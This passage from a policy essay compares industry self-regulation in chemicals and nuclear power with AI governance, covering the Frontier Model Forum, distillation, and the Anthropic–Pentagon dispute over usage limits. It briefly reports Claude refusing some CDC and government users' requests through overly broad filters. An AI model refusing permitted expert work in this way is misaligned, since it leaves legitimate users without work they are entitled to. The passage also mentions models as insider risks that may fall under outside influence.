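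Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a December 2026 project that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models did worst in the comparison. But these tests cover only models that outsiders can use, so they can't show whether a company is taking risks with a model it hasn't released.

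## Industry bodies and joint standards, in older industries and in AI

Members of an industry body can agree to follow common rules and open their work to inspection, which goes further than scorecards and outside tests. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each set up such a safety programme after a disaster, and both programmes have records long enough to study.

### Responsible Care

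In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

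The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members, but it had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

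King and Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type in that year.

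Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The finding of slower improvement is less certain. It is not statistically significant when the analysis controls for fixed differences between firms, but that analysis depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms. King and Lenox are more confident that members did not improve *faster* than non-members.

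The programme might still have helped the industry as a whole. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members didn't. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit. But in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox gave most of the credit for the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production.

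In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that King and Lenox didn't properly account for which firms chose to join. Firms that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to learn from others, and they would have improved slowly whether or not they joined. To correct for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, regulatory pressure in New Jersey might lead a firm to join, bringing its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly making that plant cleaner. They still found no average reduction in pollution, and some versions of their analysis showed an increase.

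Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 percent. They assumed that pressure from pollution regulators made firms more likely to join but did not itself make their plants safer. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

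Self-interest may explain the difference between accidents and pollution. An explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If the same is true of AI, companies will cooperate more readily against theft of their models than against dangers that mostly threaten outsiders.

### Adding outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care complained that nobody was checking what members did. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test in which a campaign group asked 192 participating plants nine questions about their safety and environmental policies in 1992. The programme required members to make these policies public, but only about 19 plants answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its test two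 years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

From 2005 the association required every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other plants before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues studied a sample of 1,460 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

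Outside audits were not enough to fix the programme. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices rather than emissions, so a company with good procedures could pass without reducing its pollution. An audit of a frontier safety policy could have the same weakness if the company sets its own danger thresholds and the auditor checks only whether it followed its own process.

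### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that before the accident, many utility managers saw nuclear plants as no different from fossil-fuel plants, and executives concentrated on output. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their own chief executives. Rees titled the best-known history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because an accident at one utility's plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

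The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in 2011. A team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. About a third of them worked for INPO full-time, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the site's data and two more at the plant, where they watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO paid industry salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected.

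INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and showed them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and other utilities might offer to lend staff. INPO kept the grades from the public, except that it congratulated the top plants at a conference dinner.

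A poor grade also cost money. The utilities insured their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which looked at the grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. It also required each utility to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever left INPO.

INPO could not close a plant itself, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. The two organisations met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant.

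### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows how much INPO depended on the regulator, the NRC. In January 1988, a senior executive at the company named Austin sent the NRC a copy of a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later they gave it the lowest grade, a 5, and Pate warned the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Managers were defensive. The next inspection, in October 1986, raised the grade only to a 4. The NRC's warnings didn't work either, even after its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

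The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers working at the plant, who went to the NRC after failing to get the company's managers to act. Internal investigators later heard that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

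Pate's letter doesn't support the National Commission's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, and it shows that the plant kept running for more than a year after receiving the lowest grade. INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It criticised the company's recovery plan and senior management, and Pate asked the company to give copies of his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and the National Commission reports that the case convinced the industry of INPO's power.

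American nuclear plants have become much safer since then. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* puts workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents at a seventh of their 1980s levels. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the insurer were pressing for improvements at the same time. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker in this respect than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

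### What separates the two cases

The chemical and nuclear industries each had a shared reputation to protect, so reputation alone can't explain why INPO put more pressure on its members. King and Lenox think the chemical association had an easier option, which was to try to change public opinion without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities would have found this harder, since they could not have explained away another major accident. They also shared an insurer. Because government regulation limited competition between them, a utility had little to gain from another's troubles or to lose by helping.

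The second difference is inspection. Responsible Care's members reported on themselves, and a careless company could use its membership to look as responsible as the others, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". INPO's teams visited the plants and judged how well people did their jobs, as well as whether the right procedures existed.

A bad grade from INPO embarrassed a chief executive in front of people whose opinion mattered to him and raised insurance costs. The chemical association also relied on embarrassment, but it had fewer findings to embarrass its members with because it had no independent inspections.

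Finally, the state could step in. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a utility if INPO failed to change the utility's behaviour. The National Commission describes what can happen without active supervision. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission introduced a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. It abandoned the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

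A regulator is useful only if it is willing to act. In 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to close it. The SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances. The following February, workers found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel vessel.

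Two main cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The nuclear industry had all four, and it also had few companies and little competition. But Responsible Care's later experience suggests that adding outside checking may achieve little without the other conditions.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, described its work to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

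All six members of the Forum have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The agreement covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The Forum also publishes guidance on testing and security, contributes to formal technical standards, and has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. INPO's budget for 2010 alone was $99 million, but the comparison is largely unfair because INPO paid for about 400 staff and regular inspections.

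The Forum has a policy against lobbying, which removes one conflict of interest that has weakened other industry bodies. The American Petroleum Institute, for example, spent years resisting a federal requirement for oil companies to adopt complete safety management systems.

Measured against the four conditions, the Forum looks more like the early version of Responsible Care than like INPO:

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
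|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Common reputation, but members compete | Common reputation and insurer, little competition | Some common reputation, but intense competition |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with peer reviews from 1996 | Expert team every two years | None in Meserole's account |
| Sanction | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance | None in Meserole's account |
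| State | Did not enforce the codes | Can close a plant, and INPO reports serious problems to it | Can restrict models, but with no formal link to the Forum |

A disaster caused by one AI company would probably bring new regulation for all of them, so each has some stake in the others' conduct. But because they can also gain from a rival's smaller failures, they have less reason than the utilities had to help a weak performer.

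Competition also makes peer inspection difficult. Nuclear plants use similar technology, so an inspector from another utility was unlikely to learn a valuable secret. The National Commission heard that oil companies might resist a body like INPO because inspectors could see proprietary technology. AI companies have even more reason to worry, because an engineer on loan from a rival could learn how a company trains its models.

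Independent inspectors would avoid this problem. King and Lenox argue that "informed outsiders" should judge compliance and administer penalties, so that companies can't use sanctions against one another for commercial advantage. An embedded evaluator, such as the METR team at Anthropic, fits this description closely but can't impose penalties. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which leading companies promised to hire external auditors, may lead to more outside checking.

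The American government has stepped in over some AI models. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, and OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. But these were decisions about particular models. An AI company can't expect, as a nuclear utility could, that a regulator will step in if it keeps ignoring its industry body.

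Membership is another weakness. The Forum includes the four highest-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index and none of the five lowest-ranked. SpaceXAI, the Chinese developers and all startups are outside it. A body made up of the more careful companies can agree on higher standards, but it has no power over the companies most likely to undercut them. Responsible Care had the opposite problem, because heavy polluters were especially likely to join, perhaps to protect their reputations.

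### Distillation

Distillation improves one AI model by training it on the outputs of a more advanced one. Companies often use it legitimately, for instance to make a cheaper version of their own model. But a competitor can open accounts under false pretences, send a rival's model huge numbers of questions and train on the answers. Meserole told the subcommittee that copying a model this way transfers its capabilities without its safeguards. If the competitor releases the resulting model openly, anyone can use those capabilities for an attack.

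Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information in early 2026 that pointed to large-scale copying by Chinese companies. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in a related measure, estimating that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026.

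Neither estimate shows how much of the change distillation caused. Chinese companies also do their own research and might have narrowed the gap without copying. The Forum's members also have a commercial reason to emphasise distillation, because they sell the models being copied. Some evidence does come from outside the companies, however. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

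Companies could detect copying more easily if they shared information, because a copier can spread its requests over many accounts and several providers, so that each company sees only part of the pattern. Useful information includes the networks that accounts connect from, how the accounts behave, and coded fingerprints of their prompts, which would let companies look for matches without showing one another the text.

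This should be one of the easiest problems for the Forum to work on, because every member loses if a foreign competitor copies American models cheaply. Yet Meserole testified that, because of antitrust law, members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation" at all about how to stop it.

If the law is the main obstacle here, members will find it even harder to cooperate where their interests conflict, such as on delaying a profitable release. The people who make this argument in Just Security have a stake in it, because they helped to develop a bill that would give such cooperation legal protection, and they concede that commercial and personal rivalries may also play a part. The Forum also already shares other information about threats under the same law. But rivalry is a less convincing explanation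 for silence about distillation than about most other subjects, since all the members want distillation to stop.

Detecting copiers may not be enough, so a company could also limit a new model to trusted customers for a few months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, to delay copying. Just Security points out that this fails if another company offers a comparable model to everybody, because a copier needs access to only one. Forum members would therefore have to coordinate their releases, and an outside company could still undo their efforts by releasing an equally good model. A strong outsider creates the same difficulty in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

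### Whether joint standards favour the largest companies

A group of leading companies could write safety rules that also protect its members' business. Large companies can spread the cost of tests and paperwork over far more customers than a startup can. Members could also treat a competitor's business model as a danger in itself. Mistral has made a similar complaint about how the AI Safety Index judges open-weight models.

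The campaign against distillation shows why people worry about this. Measures that keep dangerous capabilities from attackers may also deprive customers of cheap competing models. They could also hurt researchers. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that efforts against distillation should concentrate on measures, such as sharing threat intelligence, that also help against other threats. She added that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

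The Just Security article replies that the bill it supports, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect small developers as well as the Forum's members. Startups may need this protection more, since they have fewer lawyers to tell them what they can safely share. This answers only part of the objection, because legal permission to cooperate doesn't give a startup a place in the Forum or any influence over the Forum's standards.

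The leading companies also disagree about how strict the rules should be. Axios reports that in Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a version of a safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version that didn't go as far. This disagreement makes it less plausible that the incumbents are simply conspiring, although both could still benefit from restrictions on open models.

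Joint standards don't have to burden small companies more than large ones. Each utility's contribution to INPO depended on how many reactors it owned. An AI body could similarly charge members according to their revenue or computing power, and reserve its most expensive tests for models above a certain level of capability. A startup with a modest model would then pay little, but one that built a dangerous model would face the same tests as OpenAI, as it should for safety reasons.

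## Contracts with partners, suppliers and customers

A contract can restrain a company that would never join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum has no power over non-members, but any company that wants another's model, chips or money has to accept the provider's terms and may lose access if it breaks them.

### How rules reach the user

Developers often sell their models through other companies. The reseller agrees to the developer's usage policy, and the reseller's customers have to follow it too. For example, Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, reached the Pentagon through partner platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy these partners accepted allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but "prohibited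 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

A usage policy achieves little unless the developer can detect a breach and respond to it. A developer can run automatic filters on users' requests, reserve the right to audit the customer, or put its own staff on the project. If it finds a breach, it can suspend access or end the contract.

Cutting off a customer's access is easiest when the developer runs the model on servers it controls. Customers who download an open-weight model have their own copy, which the developer can't take back. Even with a closed model, a customer that loses its account can try to return under another name, which is one reason distillation is hard to stop.

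Investors can also set conditions. The known conditions on Google's and Amazon's financing of Anthropic concern revenue and compute, but Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI for years included a term about how powerful OpenAI's technology might become.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the term through the companies' later statements. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. In principle, this would have kept the most powerful systems out of an investor's control.

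The charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute over so much money. Willison cites a report in The Information that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial test instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. But profit is a poor measure of danger, because a system could help someone build a weapon long before it could earn that much, and a harmless system could earn it by being popular.

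OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying it, but only OpenAI's board could declare it, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI (2025)). Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030.

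The panel could therefore have settled who got paid, but the published terms gave it no say over whether a system was safe to release. Microsoft would also have kept its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement didn't define.

Another part of the October agreement came closer to restraining development. It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, which implies that earlier terms had restricted this. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. Such limits could in theory slow a race, but OpenAI described these as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they did not restrain Microsoft immediately.

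The arrangement with the panel lasted six months. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a new agreement under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, with a cap on the total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the exchange in purely commercial terms. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, and in return it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's models.

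Ending the clause removed each company's financial reason to argue about whether AGI had arrived, but also a term that would have changed who controlled the technology after a leap in capability. The public had an interest in that term but wasn't a party to the contract, so the two companies could drop it when it became inconvenient.

### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on another military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that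 existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop the Pentagon, its affiliates and other agencies from working with it. As an alternative, he threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. According to the court's account of the meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns.

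Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The General Services Administration, which supplies other agencies with AI tools, immediately suspended access to all of Anthropic's models. The Treasury, the State Department and others followed within days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic gave a court evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars could be cancelled.

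Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) told customers that the designation could legally affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, but a contractor that depended on military work might not have wanted to test that in court.

Neither side ended the supply of Claude at once. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to replace it, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep providing Anthropic's models at "nominal cost" during the transition. Anthropic never threatened to withdraw Claude during a conflict, the most obvious threat open to a supplier. Withdrawing it would have endangered soldiers who relied on it and would have supported the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier.

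Anthropic kept both limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Only part of this was customer pressure. The district court accepted that the Pentagon, like any buyer, was free to choose another AI supplier. But an order that forbids contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work uses state power, which an ordinary customer doesn't have.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It claimed to have the same two limits and a third, on automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the contract's wording, which shows how its limits differed from Anthropic's:

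| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | All lawful uses except two, in Anthropic's final offer | "All lawful purposes" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, in wording added on 2 March |
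| Technical control | Anthropic can't see or block uses | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards |
| Staff | No supervision of military use | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearance |

As written, OpenAI's ban on autonomous weapons is weaker. It applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon sets that policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen the ban. The published wording is clearest on this for a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by its 2023 date, but the phrase "Department policy" has no date.

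OpenAI also argued that its technical controls would prevent use in fully autonomous weapons whatever the agreement's wording, because such a weapon would need to run the model on board and the agreement covers only the cloud. This argument is reasonable for weapons that have to work without a connection, but less convincing for a system that selects targets in a data centre and sends the results to a weapon.

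The first version of the agreement prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After widespread criticism, OpenAI negotiated stricter terms within days (The Intercept, 2026). The new wording forbids the government from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and covers personal data the government buys from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for dispute about surveillance that begins as something else.

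OpenAI took the business, but it also told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked for the same terms to be offered to every AI company. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views.

Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic's court case in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations filed a joint brief on its side. The Pentagon still found another supplier, but the support shows that companies and workers who compete with Anthropic saw the government's treatment of it as a danger to themselves.

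### What a supplier can see

OpenAI criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, a criticism that fits Anthropic's arrangement well. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's military limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see the military's prompts, or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

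Anthropic could still ask its partners how they were using Claude, but even asking caused distrust at the Pentagon. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, who wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

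Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the use in question, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. If a supplier can lose the contract for asking a reseller about a possible breach, suppliers will probably ask less often.

In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the American missile strike on Minab, Iran, on 28 February, which killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school. The Pentagon was using an AI platform that ran Claude and struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei nevertheless said the use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

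Amodei's only basis for saying this was his general understanding of how the military worked, since Anthropic couldn't observe the decision itself. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare depends on how much a human really decides. To know whether the military is respecting that limit, a supplier must be able to tell whether someone checks each suggested target against independent evidence or approves hundreds of suggestions in a hurry. Even a careful human decision could rely on a mistaken answer from the model without breaking the usage policy.

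OpenAI's arrangement should let it see more, because it can run filters on requests and has cleared staff working with the government. But a filter that checks requests one at a time may miss what a request is for. For example, an analyst could ask for help matching two lists of names without revealing where the lists came from or what happens to the people on them. OpenAI would have to notice a breach before it could use its stated remedy, which is to end the contract.

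### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no good reason to believe that the company would sabotage its models. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after declaring Anthropic a risk. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

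On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it defines a supply chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that it covers a supplier that restricts its product for good reasons as well as one that means harm. Anthropic couldn't alter a model that the Pentagon already had, but it trained restrictions into each new version, which the Pentagon would need. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would do this to national security work.

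The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law applied only to deception or subversion, and an open restriction in a contract is neither. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, any AI company that insists on limits in military work will risk that label as well as losing the sale.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the court probably will, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

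### Choosing partners before release

A developer has more control before it gives anyone access. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave chosen partners its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior government officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later also gave government partners access. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a few partners first.

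Restricted release avoids some of the problems with usage policies. The developer can vet a small number of partners instead of looking for one dangerous customer among millions, and the partners have a strong reason to follow its terms because they can't get the same model elsewhere. Restricted release also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have similar tools.

But restricted release also lets the developer decide which companies get an early advantage. Partners can fix their own systems first, while a small company that uses the same kind of software may have to wait. The developer also gives up sales, so the restriction becomes harder to keep once a rival offers a comparable model to everyone.

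Mythos also gave Anthropic some influence over a government that had tried to stop using its products. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. The district court cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The Pentagon's designation remained in force, so Anthropic hadn't won the argument over usage limits. But officials who had called Anthropic replaceable in February had more reason to deal with it once it had a model they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

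### Customers, app stores and insurers

Some customers have pressed for fewer restrictions, including the Pentagon and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to allow the uses the agency needed. The CDC's complaint was reasonable, because filters that stop the public from asking dangerous questions about disease can also stop experts from doing their jobs. But a developer that hears mostly from customers whose requests it has refused will learn more about the drawbacks of its safeguards than about their benefits.

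A business that gives an AI agent access to its files or payments has a more direct interest in safety, because the agent could harm the business itself. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to treat AI models as insider risks, like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. He also thought an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

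Following this advice would limit the damage from a bad model, whoever made it. It could also push developers to make agents that need less supervision. If customers have to restrict and supervise every agent, such agents are cheaper to use, and their developers can charge more. However, Askell and colleagues' argument about buyers suggests that customers would mainly reward the reliability they can observe when they use an agent.

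App stores have a different kind of leverage because they can remove a chatbot from where most people get phone apps. SpaceXAI's Grok is an obvious candidate for such pressure, after people used it to create sexual images of others, including minors. Apple and Google can judge a case like this without inspecting the model's training, since the images are visible and their developer rules can apply to what an app produces. But users can still reach a removed chatbot through its website, and Google's decisions about Grok would affect a competitor of its own Gemini.

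Insurers could charge careless companies more before they cause harm. The nuclear industry's insurer charged the best-run plants less, which it could do only because expert teams inspected and graded every site. An AI insurer without similar information would have to charge careful and careless companies about the same. It might instead exclude damage caused by AI from its policies, which would protect the insurer without making any developer safer. Premiums would also do little to prevent the largest disasters, which no insurer could cover.

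### When the other side can leave

A supplier's limits on its model last only if the customer prefers the limited model to its best alternative. Suppose a customer values the leading model at 10 a year without limits and 9 with them. A rival sells an unrestricted model worth 8 to the customer, and switching would cost 0.5. The customer accepts the limits, because switching would yield only 7.5. If the rival's model improves to 9.8, switching yields 9.3 and the customer leaves.

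A customer accepts a supplier's limits only if they hurt it less than switching to a rival would, counting both the disruption of switching and the loss of a better product. Close competition between developers therefore weakens their usage policies as well as their willingness to delay a release. This helps explain why Hegseth could praise Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and still threaten to replace it.

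If the rival insists on the same limits, the customer would instead stay with the first supplier, because the rival's improved model would be worth 8.8 to the customer, or 8.3 after the cost of switching. Both suppliers could keep their limits even if neither had much of a lead, as long as the customer prefers a restricted model to none.

A business partner that profits from risky conduct is unlikely to object to it. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and earns a share of its revenue, up to a cap, so a safety delay that reduced OpenAI's sales would cost Microsoft money too. A partner may also depend on the other company too much to threaten it. Anthropic could hardly leave Amazon or Google over their conduct when it has promised each of them more than $100 billion for computing capacity.

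OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. This could have created a common minimum, although a lower one than Anthropic wanted. If suppliers explicitly agreed to refuse anything less, they might break competition law, so each company has to decide whether to hold out without a promise that the others will.

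## Public criticism, cross-testing and competition for staff

Rival AI companies can check one another's conduct by criticising one another in public, testing one another's models and competing for the same researchers. Most rivals have no contract with each other, so they cannot apply pressure by cutting off supply.

### Why a rival's criticism counts for less

Public criticism hurts a company only if customers, recruits or regulators act on it, though press coverage alone can sometimes embarrass it into changing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so only after journalists revealed that the policy contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit what staff may say against the company.

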